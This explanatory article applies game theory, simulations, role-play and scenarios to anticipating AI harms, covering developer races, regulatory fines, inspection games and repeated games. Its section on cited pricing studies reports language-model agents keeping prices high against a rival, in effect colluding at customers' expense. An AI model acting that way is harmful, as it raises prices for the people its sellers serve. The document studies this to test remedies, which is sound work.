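# Anticipating harms from AI with games and scenarios: formal models, simulations, role-play and written stories

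## Four kinds of exercise and the simple game they start from

Anticipating harms from artificial intelligence (AI) means working out what AI systems, or the people who build and use them, might do wrong and how to prevent it. Companies, governments and researchers do this partly through exercises that play out situations that have not yet happened. Four kinds of exercise are common: mathematical games, which researchers solve on paper; simulations, in which computer programs make the choices; role-play, in which people make the choices; and written scenarios, which are stories about a possible future. Much of the theory starts from a simple game in which two developers (companies or state projects that build AI models) each choose once between caution and speed.

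### Four separate tasks

Anticipating a harm involves four tasks that are easy to confuse: naming the harm, finding the incentives that produce it, estimating how likely it is, and testing responses. When sellers let software set their prices, for example, the harm is that customers pay more than they would in a competitive market. The incentive is that two sellers both earn more while prices stay high, even though each could win customers by undercutting the other. Estimating how likely this is requires evidence from real markets. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), a paper on pricing by language models (AI systems that learn from text), cites a finding that petrol stations' margins in Germany rose after two local rivals both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. To test a response, a researcher might hide each seller's prices from the other's software and see whether prices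 fall.

Success at one task doesn't carry over to the next. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) identifies six ways in which AI causes harm, based on more than 200 cases from the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit register of harms and near misses. Three are intentional, with people building a system to do harm, misusing an ordinary one, or attacking one. The other three are failures of the AI, failures of the humans who oversee it, and harm from a working system in the wrong setting. These categories are useful for choosing responses, since better security helps against attacks but not against harm from a system in the wrong setting. However, the study gives no probabilities. The database relies on journalism, so it over-represents incidents that attract attention, and slow harms such as students' overreliance on AI rarely enter it.

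The European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for the most advanced AI models also keeps the tasks separate. In the English text on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, companies that sign agree, under separate headings, to identify risks, write scenarios for each one, model the risk from those scenarios, estimate its probability and severity, and adopt suitable safeguards. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026) similarly separates forecasting methods by purpose. It lists the Delphi method (repeated rounds of expert surveys) for spotting trends, scenario planning for working out implications, and backcasting (reasoning backwards from a desired future) for arriving at actions.

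### The four kinds of exercise

A game, in the mathematical sense, is a model of a situation in which each party's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. The modeller specifies the parties, their options and how good each outcome is for each party, then calculates which choices are stable. *LLM Driven Processes to Foster Explainable AI* (Pehlke and Jansen, 2025) presents software that does this from a written description of a conflict. A language model identifies the parties, proposes their options and scores every combination, and an ordinary program then calculates the stable outcomes. Every step before the calculation is a matter of judgement, whether a language model or a person does it.

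*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives a full-scale example. Two developers choose at every moment how fast to advance, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety research advances at its own steady rate. Once the leading developer gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, only racing is stable. When it is high, racing is unstable, but it is stable for the leader to hold back until safety research catches up. At intermediate levels of risk, both patterns are stable. Racing can remain stable even when safety research advances almost as fast as development can. Because the modeller chooses the size of the risk, the result shows when developers would race but not how dangerous the race is.

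In a simulation, researchers specify the rules, the programs that play and the information each program receives, then run it many times and record what happens. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, did this for two sellers of identical goods, where every customer buys from the cheaper one. Theory predicts that prices fall nearly to cost. With seven conventional learning algorithms, 25 of the 28 possible pairings ended close to that level after ten million rounds. But when language models posted a price every round and saw the rival's past prices, two of them could keep prices high. When they set a pricing plan only every 25 rounds, from a summary of past results, prices moved toward the competitive level. Researchers can therefore use a simulation to find a harm that nobody wrote into the rules and to test a remedy for it. However,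 the results can depend on details of the set-up that might differ in a real market.

Role-play puts people in the parts of ministers, company heads or advisers and has them decide what to do as events unfold, as in Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build advanced AI. A facilitator runs the session and decides what the players' actions lead to. Organisers often call a guided session built around a crisis a tabletop exercise. The input is an opening situation, a set of roles and the facilitator's judgement. The output is a record of people's decisions and the reasons they gave, sometimes including moves the designers had not thought of. Each session follows only one path, so it is a poor basis for estimating a probability. Role-play differs from laboratory experiments such as the one in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), where people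 play a mathematical game, choosing between fixed actions for fixed rewards.

A scenario writer starts from assumptions about technology, politics and society and works out a plausible course of events. *From Prediction to Foresight* (2025) describes the result as a range of possible futures, one for each set of assumptions, rather than a single forecast. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, read a detailed 2025 scenario of AI development by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues as predicting, though not endorsing, a race between the United States and China. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches skilled people at every kind of mental work.) A story can link causes that no small model would contain, and non-specialists can write one. However, its characters do whatever the author finds believable, without a calculation or a live opponent to check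 those choices.

### The two-developer example

The simplest mathematical game about AI development has two developers as players. Each chooses between Safe, which is slower and includes precautions, and Unsafe, which is faster and omits them. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one player. It has no unit and covers whatever that developer cares about, from profit to fear of an accident. In each cell below, the first developer's payoff comes first.

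| | Second developer: Safe | Second developer: Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **First developer: Safe** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **First developer: Unsafe** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is the action with the highest payoff for a player, given what the other player does. If the second developer chooses Safe, the first gets 3 from Safe and 5 from Unsafe. If the second chooses Unsafe, the first gets 0 from Safe and 1 from Unsafe. Unsafe is the best response in both cases, which makes it a dominant action, so a developer doesn't need to guess what its rival will do. If a developer believes that its rival will choose Safe with probability *p*, its average payoff is 5*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 4*p* from Unsafe and 3*p* from Safe. Unsafe is better for every value of *p*, and its advantage is largest when the developer is certain that its rival will choose Safe.

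The payoffs are symmetric, so both developers choose Unsafe and get 1 each. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own choice. If either developer switched to Safe, its payoff would drop from 1 to 0. No other cell is a Nash equilibrium. When both choose Safe, either can raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by switching to Unsafe, and when only one chooses Safe, that developer can raise its payoff from 0 to 1 by switching.

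Both developers would prefer getting 3 each to the equilibrium outcome, and both know it. A promise made beforehand doesn't help, because a developer that trusts the other's promise still gets 5 by breaking its own. This can happen even when both developers are careful and well informed.

This argument depends only on the order of the payoffs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use 4, 3, 2 and 0 where the table has 5, 3, 1 and 0, and reach the same equilibrium. They use their table to illustrate the case for racing, which they go on to dispute. The sizes of the payoffs matter when someone adds them together or weights them by probability. With the payoffs used here, two Safe developers get 6 between them, a mixed pair gets 5, and two Unsafe developers get 2.

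The example performs only one of the four tasks, which is to show an incentive. It includes no estimate of how often Unsafe development ends in an accident, and harm to the public matters in it only to the extent that the developers care about that harm.

### Four standard two-by-two games

Changing the order of the payoffs changes the problem. Game theorists label the payoffs with four letters, which in the two-developer example mean:

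- T (temptation): what a lone Unsafe developer gets
- R (reward): what each gets when both are Safe
- P (punishment): what each gets when both are Unsafe
- S (the "sucker's payoff"): what a lone Safe developer gets

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) matches well-known games of this size to situations in AI safety. Four of its pairings appear below, with numbers adapted from the two-developer example.

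| Game | Order of payoffs | Numbers | Equilibria without randomising | AI risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | T > R > P > S | T 5, R 3, P 1, S 0 | Both Unsafe | Capability race |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | T 5, R 3, S 0, P −5 | One Safe, one Unsafe | Brinkmanship |
| Stag Hunt | R > T and R > P > S | R 3, T 2, P 1, S 0 | Both Safe, or both Unsafe | Adopting a safety practice |
| Coordination | Either match beats any mismatch | Match 3, mismatch 0 | Either match | Standard-setting |

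The two-developer example in its original form is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Such a game needs a dominant action, and it also needs the payoff when both players cooperate (R) to exceed the payoff when both defect (P). A single round of the race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* meets only the first condition. Unsafe is dominant, but two Unsafe players get 2 each and two Safe players get only 1 each, so both would do worse if they both switched to Safe. This game is called Deadlock. The experimenters turned the whole race into a dilemma by adding a risk of losing everything at the end, and that risk grows with every Unsafe choice.

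In Chicken, everyone does worst when both sides play Unsafe. Two states in a crisis might each threaten to let automated weapons respond without human approval, hoping that the other backs down. If one is sure to press on, the other does better to yield, so each tries to look as if it won't yield. There is also an equilibrium in which both choose at random. With the numbers in the table, each plays Unsafe with probability 2/7, which leaves the other side equally well off with either action. Both then play Unsafe 4 times in 49, or about 8% of the time, resulting in a disaster that neither wanted.

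Stag Hunt removes the temptation to choose Unsafe when the other developer chooses Safe. Suppose that two developers could both delay their releases for a demanding safety test, and that each would gain more if both ran the test than if it skipped the test while the other ran it. The remaining obstacle is that each may doubt the other will run it. If *p* is the probability a developer assigns to its rival choosing Safe, the table's numbers give an average payoff of 3*p* for Safe and 1 + *p* for Unsafe, so a developer chooses Safe only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same.

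Researchers still disagree about whether the race to build advanced AI is a Prisoner's Dilemma or something closer to a Stag Hunt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) recounts the argument of Katzke and Futerman, and of Young, that the race is a "trust dilemma", in which the danger of great-power war and loss of control is so great that restraint on both sides is the only sound course for a rational state. In the notation above, the disagreement is over whether T exceeds R. A state will think it does if it expects to win the race and survive, but not if it expects the winner to lose control of what it has built. A model can't settle this because the modeller chooses the values of T and R.

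In a coordination game, the players' interests do not conflict. For example, two developers might have to choose between two equally good formats for reporting accidents. Either format works if both developers use it, but harm can result if they choose differently, such as when one company's systems cannot read the other's warning. If each developer prefers its own format but would still rather match than not, the game is called Battle of the Sexes.

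Many AI harms fit none of these games. Hoffmann counts at least eleven incidents of wrongful arrest after faulty facial recognition, and a faulty match can be explained without a rival. Cobben and colleagues had a language model sort a register of 1,612 AI risks into games, and it classified only 604 as involving a strategic interaction between several parties.

### What the example assumes

Even for harms that do come from rivalry, the two-developer example is a drastic simplification. It has only two players, and neither is ahead, richer or more exposed to the consequences of an accident. They choose once, at the same moment, so neither can see the other's decision first or respond to it later. Each knows the other's payoffs as well as its own. The example leaves out regulators, customers and anyone who might inspect a developer, fine it or pay it to be careful. A modeller can relax each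 of these assumptions.

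## Changing the order of moves: what happens when a regulator is added

The two developers in the example choose at the same time, and nobody supervises them. In practice, a developer often sees what a rival has released before deciding, and a regulator may announce rules before either developer acts. Game theorists describe such situations in extensive form, as a tree that shows the order of moves and what each player knows when it moves.

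### Game trees and backward induction

Each branching point of the tree belongs to one player, each branch is an action, and each path ends in a payoff for each player. Suppose the first developer chooses Safe or Unsafe and the second sees that choice before making its own. The second developer then has two branching points, one after each choice, and the four endings have the same payoffs as the four cells of the original table. If the second developer can't see the first one's choice, it doesn't know which of its two points it has reached. The tree represents simultaneous moves this way, by grouping the two points into an information set, and a player has to choose the same action at every point in a set.

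When every player can see all earlier moves, we can solve the game tree by backward induction, starting from the last move. Unsafe is a dominant action, so the second developer chooses it whatever the first has done. Knowing this, the first developer also chooses Unsafe, which gives it 1 instead of the 0 it would get from Safe, so taking turns does not solve a Prisoner's Dilemma.

Having one developer move first does change Stag Hunt and Chicken. In Stag Hunt, the second developer matches whatever the first has done, so the first chooses Safe and both get 3. In Chicken, the first developer chooses Unsafe, and the second chooses Safe because 0 is better than −5.

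Chicken with turns also has a Nash equilibrium that relies on an empty threat. The second developer threatens to choose Unsafe whatever the first does. If the first believes this, its best choice is Safe, and neither gains by changing only its own plan. The threat is empty because, if the first did choose Unsafe, the second would rather choose Safe and get 0 than choose Unsafe and get −5. Subgame-perfect equilibrium rules out such threats by requiring the developers' plans to remain a Nash equilibrium after every possible history, including those nobody expects. Backward induction finds only subgame-perfect equilibria.

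### Committing first

A regulator's threats can be empty too. Suppose that suing a developer lowers the regulator's payoff by 1. Once the developer has cut corners and the harm is done, the regulator does better not to sue, and a developer that foresees this will ignore the threat. The regulator needs a way to commit itself beforehand, such as a law that makes the penalty automatic.

In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower observes it and then chooses its best response. The leader does at least as well as in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, because it could always commit to its part in that equilibrium. (This assumes that a follower who is indifferent between two responses picks the one the leader prefers.)

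Zhang, Yue and Fang (2022), in *A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance*, use this structure for regulators and AI companies. They argue that companies should lead in ordinary civilian uses such as product recommendations, where mistakes do little harm and regulators can't easily foresee how the technology will develop. They say the regulator should lead in medicine, finance, self-driving cars and military uses, and for any system above some threshold of capability. Their reasons for this division are plausible, but they do not derive it from payoffs or calculate an equilibrium for either arrangement, so the framework mostly identifies what a modeller would have to specify.

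### A fine that works and a fine that is too small

In the two-developer example, suppose the regulator moves first and announces an expected fine *f* for Unsafe, which is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A lone Unsafe developer then gets 5 − *f*, and two Unsafe developers get 1 − *f* each. Safe is the better choice against a Safe rival if *f* is above 2, and against an Unsafe rival if *f* is above 1. An expected fine above 2 therefore makes Safe best whatever the rival does, so both developers choose Safe, get 3 each and never pay the fine.

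Below 1, the game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma. Between 1 and 2 it becomes Chicken, as with an expected fine of 1.5:

| | Second developer: Safe | Second developer: Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **First developer: Safe** | 3, 3 | 0, 3.5 |
| **First developer: Unsafe** | 3.5, 0 | −0.5, −0.5 |

As in the earlier version of Chicken, there are three equilibria. In two of them, only one developer plays Unsafe. In the third, both choose at random, here playing Unsafe with probability 2 − *f*, or one half, so both are Unsafe a quarter of the time and at least one is Unsafe three quarters of the time. The fine has therefore prevented many accidents if an accident requires two Unsafe developers, but few or none if one is enough.

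The regulator also can't choose which equilibrium the developers settle on. In an example from *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026), a leader has two actions, and its two followers have two possible equilibria after either one. The leader takes the first action hoping for the equilibrium in which it loses only 2, but the followers prefer the other one, and the leader loses 200. The second action would have limited its loss to 6. A cautious regulator would judge a fine of 1.5 by the worst equilibrium it allows, and *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) takes this approach to designing audits.

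All this assumes that the regulator knows the payoffs. The threshold of 2 is what a developer gains by being Unsafe when its rival is Safe (5 − 3). Suppose the regulator sets an expected fine of 2.2 to leave a margin, but a lone Unsafe developer actually gets 5.5. After the fine it keeps 3.3, which is still more than 3, so the developers are playing Chicken again. A much larger fine would prevent this, and it does no harm in this model because Safe developers never pay it. But real inspectors make mistakes, so a very large fine would sometimes fall on a careful developer.

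The chance of detection matters as much as the size of the fine. In an example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a defect in a checked control 80% of the time. The auditor then has a 32% chance of finding a given defect in one audit and about a 69% chance over three annual audits. With a 32% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed 6.25 for the expected fine to exceed 2.

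### The inspection game

So far the chance of detection has been fixed. But inspections cost money, and a regulator that expects everyone to comply would rather not pay for them. Suppose a developer gains 2 by cheating and pays a fine of 4 if caught. The fine doesn't count as income for the regulator. An undetected breach does harm of 10. An inspection costs the regulator 1 and always catches a breach in time to prevent that harm. In each cell, the developer's payoff comes first.

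| | Regulator inspects | Regulator does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer complies** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |
| **Developer cheats** | −2, −1 | 2, −10 |

No cell is stable. If the developer complies, the regulator stops inspecting. The developer then cheats, the regulator resumes inspecting, and the developer complies again. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random, each with the probability that leaves the other indifferent between its two options. If the regulator inspects with probability *p*, the developer's expected payoff from cheating is 2 − 4*p*, which equals the 0 from complying when *p* is one half. If the developer cheats with probability *q*, the regulator's expected loss from not inspecting is 10*q*, which equals its loss from inspecting when *q* is one tenth. The regulator's expected loss in equilibrium is 1.

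If the regulator moves first and commits to inspecting slightly more than half the time, and the developer knows this, cheating has a negative expected payoff and the developer complies. The regulator's loss falls to about 0.5, all of it from inspections that find nothing.

Without commitment, higher fines can lead to more undetected breaches. If the fine doubles to 8, the regulator needs to inspect only a quarter of the time to keep the developer indifferent between cheating and complying. The developer still cheats a tenth of the time, because its rate of cheating depends only on the regulator's costs, so undetected breaches rise from 5% to 7.5% of cases. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) calls this the "paradox of penalties". In the laboratory experiments it cites, higher penalties did reduce inspection, but they also deterred offenders more than the theory predicts.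 With commitment there is no paradox, and the higher fine halves the cost of deterrence to about 0.25.

Committing to an inspection rate is hard because once the developer has complied, each inspection is a waste, so the regulator is always tempted to skip it. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* mentions one remedy, delegating the work to a supervisor with its own rewards for monitoring, but the supervisor may collude with the developer. The developer must also believe the inspection rate. *LLM-Stackelberg Games* (2025) points out that followers usually see only what the leader did, not the probabilities behind it. For example, a developer that has escaped inspection twice can't tell whether the rate is 51% or 20%.

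Commitment also makes a wrong estimate of the developer's gain more harmful to the regulator. Suppose the regulator commits to inspecting 51% of the time, but the developer really gains 3 from cheating, not 2. The developer's expected gain from cheating is then 3 − 4 × 0.51, or 0.96, so it cheats every time. The regulator's expected loss is 0.51 from inspections plus 4.9 from undetected breaches, more than five times its loss of 1 in the equilibrium without commitment. A regulator that is unsure of the developer's gain can inspect more often to allow for error. Inspecting 80% of the time deters any developer whose gain is below 3.2, and the regulator then loses 0.8, which is still less than it would lose without commitment.

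In *Governing AI Forgetting*, Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) compare secret and announced audits of the legal duty to remove people's data from AI models when they ask. The operator of a model decides how thoroughly to remove the data, knowing that more thorough removal makes the model less accurate. The auditor decides how many tests to run, and any one test can miss a failure. Announcing the number of tests in advance always raises the auditor's payoff, as the leader's advantage implies, but it can weaken compliance. This auditor counts fines as revenue, and if it cares enough about money, it commits to fewer tests. In the example above, where fines bring the regulator nothing and the harm of 10 is much larger than the cost of inspecting, commitment strengthens compliance. Lin and colleagues also assume that the auditor knows how much accuracy the operator loses by complying, though an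 operator has good reason to exaggerate that loss.

### When weak regulation lowers safety

An inspection game has one developer, but many AI products pass through two companies. One builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it for a use such as medical screening. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, ask which of the two a regulator should target. The moves in their game come in this order:

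1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for the general-purpose developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The general-purpose developer brings the technology to safety level *x*, or withdraws.
4. The specialist raises it to a final level *y*, or withdraws. If either withdraws, both get 0.

In the simplest version, revenue equals *y*, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. If the general-purpose developer's share of revenue is *d*, its payoff is *dy* − *x*² and the specialist's is (1 − *d*)*y* − (*y* − *x*)².

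Backward induction starts with the specialist. Without regulation, the specialist adds (1 − *d*)/2 to the safety level it receives. The general-purpose developer anticipates this and chooses *d*/2. Final safety is therefore 0.5 however they split the revenue. With an equal split, each company adds 0.25 and gets a payoff of 0.1875.

Now suppose the regulator requires a final safety level of 0.4 from the specialist and nothing from the general-purpose developer. Final safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4, because the general-purpose developer can now add nothing and leave the specialist to meet the requirement alone. The specialist would still get 0.2 − 0.16 = 0.04, which is better than withdrawing. The general-purpose developer gets half of 0.4 at no cost, or 0.2, which is more than the 0.1875 it got before.

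Without the floor, this trick would fail because a specialist that received an entirely unsafe model would raise its safety only to 0.25, and the general-purpose developer would earn too little.

A floor on the specialist alone lowers safety exactly when the floor is below the level the companies would reach without regulation and the general-purpose developer earns more by doing the minimum that keeps the specialist in the market than it would earn without regulation. If the companies split revenue equally, both conditions hold for floors between 0.375 and 0.5. Lower floors change nothing, and a floor of 0.5 or more can't reduce safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that some floor just below the unregulated level lowers safety whenever both companies get a share of the revenue. The loss can be small. In their worked example, a floor of 0.49 reduces safety from 0.50 to 0.49. They found the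 same pattern by computer when the companies also invest in performance.

By contrast, regulating both companies, with a floor of 0.5 for the general-purpose developer and 1 for the specialist, doubles final safety to 1 and raises each company's payoff from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both would have liked to invest this much anyway, but the specialist would have cut back once the general-purpose developer had invested. Regulation makes their promise enforceable, so companies in this position might reasonably ask for it.

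To avoid the harmful range, the regulator has to know how safe the products would be without the rule, and it may also need to know how a private contract splits the revenue. With an equal split, a floor of 0.35 has no effect, but if the general-purpose developer takes 90% of the revenue, the same floor reduces safety from 0.5 to 0.35. Erring on the high side is less risky, because at an equal split the companies withdraw only if the floor is above 2. The result also depends on customers paying for safety, since otherwise unregulated safety would be zero and no floor could lower it.

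### The Poisoned Apple effect

The regulator in that model announces its rule and never revises it. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) examines a regulator that updates its rules each time a new language model comes out. Two parties, Alice and Bob, each pick a language model to deal on their behalf. The regulator decides how they deal, such as whether the parties can exchange messages, how many rounds they have and what each knows about the other.

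The data come from GLEE, an earlier benchmark that Shapira and others built for a different purpose. It covers 13 models from 2024 and early 2025, which made 587,000 decisions in about 80,000 simulated games of bargaining, trading and persuasion. Shapira and colleagues averaged each side's payoff for every set of rules and every pair of models. This gave them a table like the one for the two developers, except that each side's action is its choice of model. They calculated the Nash equilibria of each table and assumed that the regulator picks the rules with the fairest or the most efficient equilibrium outcome. Then they simulated the release of one more model by making it available to both sides and repeating the calculation. They did this for every possible starting set of at least two models, which came to 53,079 releases for each type of game and each of the regulator's goals.

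In one bargaining example, four models are available and the regulator wants a fair split. Under the fairest rules, Alice gets 0.49 and Bob 0.50, and fairness is 1.000, the maximum. Then a fifth model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, is released. If the rules stayed the same, Alice would switch to it and fairness would fall to 0.976. The regulator therefore changes the rules so that each side knows how much the other loses from delay, which brings fairness to 0.990. Under the new rules, neither side uses the new model, but Alice gets 0.52 and Bob 0.46.

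Shapira and colleagues call this the Poisoned Apple effect. A release counts as a case if the regulator changes the rules, one side gains while the other loses, and nobody ends up using the new model. In some settings, about three in ten of the releases that helped one side and hurt the other met this definition. The effect was more common when the regulator could ban one model. In bargaining with a regulator that wants fairness, the rate rose from 25.0% to 40.6%. With more combinations of rules and bans available, the best policy is more likely to change after a release. The rate eventually falls when the regulator can ban many models.

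The evidence does not fully support the word "manipulation" in the title. Nobody in the study decides to release a model to influence the regulator, and Shapira and colleagues say they left such decisions out. The regulator's response is also reasonable, since Bob would have got only 0.40 under the old rules. The study does show that the effect arises often with payoffs from real language models, whereas earlier theory had mostly relied on invented examples.

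The result depends heavily on the regulator being well informed. The regulator knows what every pair of models would do under every set of rules, treats averages from simulations as exact, and rewrites the rules for a gain in fairness of 0.014. A slower or less certain regulator would often leave the rules unchanged, and Alice could then gain only by using the new model.

### When developers know more than the regulator

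Real regulators know much less than this. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up and how their models did in internal tests, and they keep much of this private. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) adds that they may be especially reluctant to publish test results that reveal weak safeguards. A game tree represents this private information with information sets. The regulator and rival developers have to act without knowing which situation they are in, and they can learn only from what the developer chooses to do.

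*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a developer that has found verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability. If the developer publishes a warning, others can protect themselves. But dangerous capabilities are more common in advanced projects, so a rival can also infer from the warning that it may be falling behind. Ding's real-world example is Anthropic's disclosure in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. Ding notes that it's impossible to tell from public records whether the disclosure changed the plans of Anthropic's competitor OpenAI.

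In Ding's numerical illustration, 70% of developers with such evidence are advanced. The rival gains by speeding up only if it thinks the sender is at least 60% likely to be advanced. If the rival speeds up, an advanced developer loses 3 and a less advanced one loses only 1. Reporting also lowers each developer's payoff by a private amount between 0 and 12, while a warning raises it by 4.

If the rival never reacted to warnings, both types of developer would report equally often, 70% of warnings would come from advanced developers, and the rival would want to speed up. If it always sped up after a warning, so many advanced developers would stay silent that their share of warnings would drop to about 44%, and the rival would no longer want to speed up. In equilibrium, the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. Advanced developers report 18% of the time and the others 28%, so 60% of warnings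 come from advanced developers, which is the share at which the rival is indifferent between speeding up and not.

A regulator might want to pay developers for warnings. In this model, a reward of 1.725 reduces the risk of an accident the most. Above 4.2, the rival speeds up so often that warnings do more harm than good. The regulator would struggle to notice that the reward was too high. Until the rival reacts to every warning, a higher reward brings more warnings, but the share of warnings that come from advanced developers stays at 60%. To find the right reward, the regulator would have to know how much each developer stands to lose from an accident and from a faster rival.

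Two of Ding's findings require less knowledge. When developers get no reward for warning, voluntary warnings always lower the risk, because a developer that cares about the accident wouldn't go to the trouble of issuing a warning that made one more likely. This may not hold if the warning protects the developer's own users while the faster rival endangers other people. The second finding is that it helps if developers can also report confidentially to those who can fix the problem. In the illustration, the rival then speeds up after only 8% of public warnings. Adding the confidential channel makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large, even though confidential reports reach fewer defenders.

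Another approach is to design rules that lead developers with non-compliant systems to stay out of the market. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) considers a regulator that can test how a company's system behaves but can't look inside it. The company pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence that lets it earn more if its test results are good. The regulator sets the terms so that a company whose system breaks the rules expects to earn less than the fee, while one that complies expects to earn more. The regulator doesn't need to know which kind of company it faces, because a company that knows its system breaks the rules won't enter.

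Singh and colleagues prove that such a scheme can separate the two kinds perfectly only if mixing bad systems always gives another bad system and the set of bad systems includes its own boundary. Ordinary checklists often break the first condition. Suppose a rule requires a score above 70 on each of two tests. One system scores 100 and 50, another scores 50 and 100, and both fail. A company that sends each query to one of them at random averages 75 on both tests and passes, without improving either system.

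## Repeating the game and choosing an equilibrium concept

Like regulation, the prospect of future dealings can restrain developers. They release one model after another, and each developer can react to what its rival did last time. Game theorists call this a repeated game, in which the players face the same choice many times and know what happened in earlier rounds.

### The threat of permanent racing

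Suppose the two developers play the original example repeatedly. Payoffs in later rounds count for less than payoffs now. With a discount factor δ (delta) of 0.8, a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth 0.8 now. The discount factor accounts for both impatience and the chance that the game ends before the next round. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, for instance, the race continued with probability 0.8 after each round from the fifth onward.

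Under a strategy called the grim trigger, a developer chooses Safe until somebody chooses Unsafe, and then chooses Unsafe forever. If both developers follow it, each gets 3 in every round, for a discounted total of 3/(1 − δ). A developer that switches to Unsafe first gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Staying Safe is at least as good when δ is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half. *Playing Against the Machine* (2026) gives the general formula, (T − R)/(T − P). At δ = 0.8, staying Safe is worth 15 and switching is worth 9. At δ = 0.4, they are worth 5 and about 5.7, so the threat of retaliation does not deter a developer from switching.

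The threat is credible because once both developers have switched to Unsafe, neither can gain by going back to Safe alone. The strategies therefore form a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

The threshold of one half applies only if each developer notices a breach at once. If a breach goes unnoticed for two rounds, δ must be at least 0.71, and for three rounds, at least 0.79. A shorter punishment also requires a higher δ, at least 0.62 if both developers return to Safe after two rounds of Unsafe. One round of punishment is never enough, because a developer gains 2 from the breach now and loses only 2 a round later. But if punishment is permanent, a single false alarm ends all restraint.

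Repeating the game no longer sustains cooperation if both developers know which round is last. Suppose they know that they will play exactly ten rounds. In round ten, there are no later rounds for their choices to affect, so both choose Unsafe. Their choices in round nine therefore can't change what happens in round ten, so both choose Unsafe in round nine as well, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A developer that expects a particular release to settle the race is in a similar position as that release approaches.

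But this argument requires the players to be completely certain of each other's payoffs. In *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) prove that a long game with a known end can support nearly the same outcomes as an endless one if the players are slightly unsure of each other's payoffs. Roughly, if others think a developer might prefer to be cautious when they are, even one that doesn't will benefit from acting as if it did until near the end.

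### Too many equilibria

Repeating the game makes restraint possible, along with many other outcomes. In the two-developer example, a developer can always secure at least 1 per round by choosing Unsafe. Fudenberg and Maskin showed that sufficiently patient players can reach, in a subgame-perfect equilibrium, any average payoffs the game allows that give each player more than it can secure alone. Game theorists call results of this kind folk theorems because they knew the basic version long before anyone published it.

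For patient developers, all of these patterns are therefore equilibria:

- Both are always Safe and average 3 each.
- They take turns being Unsafe and average 2.5 each.
- One is Unsafe every other round while its rival is always Safe, so they average 4 and 1.5.
- Both are Unsafe in nine rounds out of ten and average 1.2 each.

Both developers choosing Unsafe in every round also remains an equilibrium, whatever the discount factor. Rasmusen (1992) describes the folk theorem as the claim that an infinitely repeated game has many equilibrium outcomes. This makes behavior harder to forecast. The one-shot game gave a definite prediction, that both developers would choose Unsafe. In the repeated game they might do so never, always or anything in between, and the payoffs alone can't narrow the range.

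Experiments are then needed to find out what players actually do. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six language-model players from 2024 and 2025 play four games in which cooperation helps everyone but each player gains by defecting. They rescaled the results so that 0 means everyone defected and 1 means everyone cooperated. The average was 0.07 in one-shot play and 0.59 when a pair played repeatedly without knowing when the game would end. Changing the continuation probability between 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 made little difference. This is a weak test of the theory, because the threshold with their Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs is again one half, so all three values allow cooperation. Comparing values on either side of the threshold, such as 0.4 and 0.6, would be a better test.

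### One fined example, several forecasts

The choice of equilibrium concept can change a forecast even when the payoffs stay the same. This can happen in the example with an expected fine of 1.5, where two Safe developers get 3 each, two Unsafe developers get −0.5 each, and a lone Unsafe developer gets 3.5 while its rival gets 0.

In the mixed equilibrium, each player independently chooses Unsafe half the time, so both are Unsafe a quarter of the time, and each then loses 0.5. Either action gives a player an average of 1.5, since (3 + 0)/2 and (3.5 − 0.5)/2 are equal.

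A correlated equilibrium uses a mediator to remove this problem. The mediator draws an outcome at random and privately recommends to each developer its action in that outcome. The recommendations form an equilibrium if neither developer gains by disobeying. Suppose the mediator never draws the outcome in which both are Unsafe and draws the other three equally often. Each developer then averages a payoff of (3 + 3.5 + 0)/3, or about 2.17.

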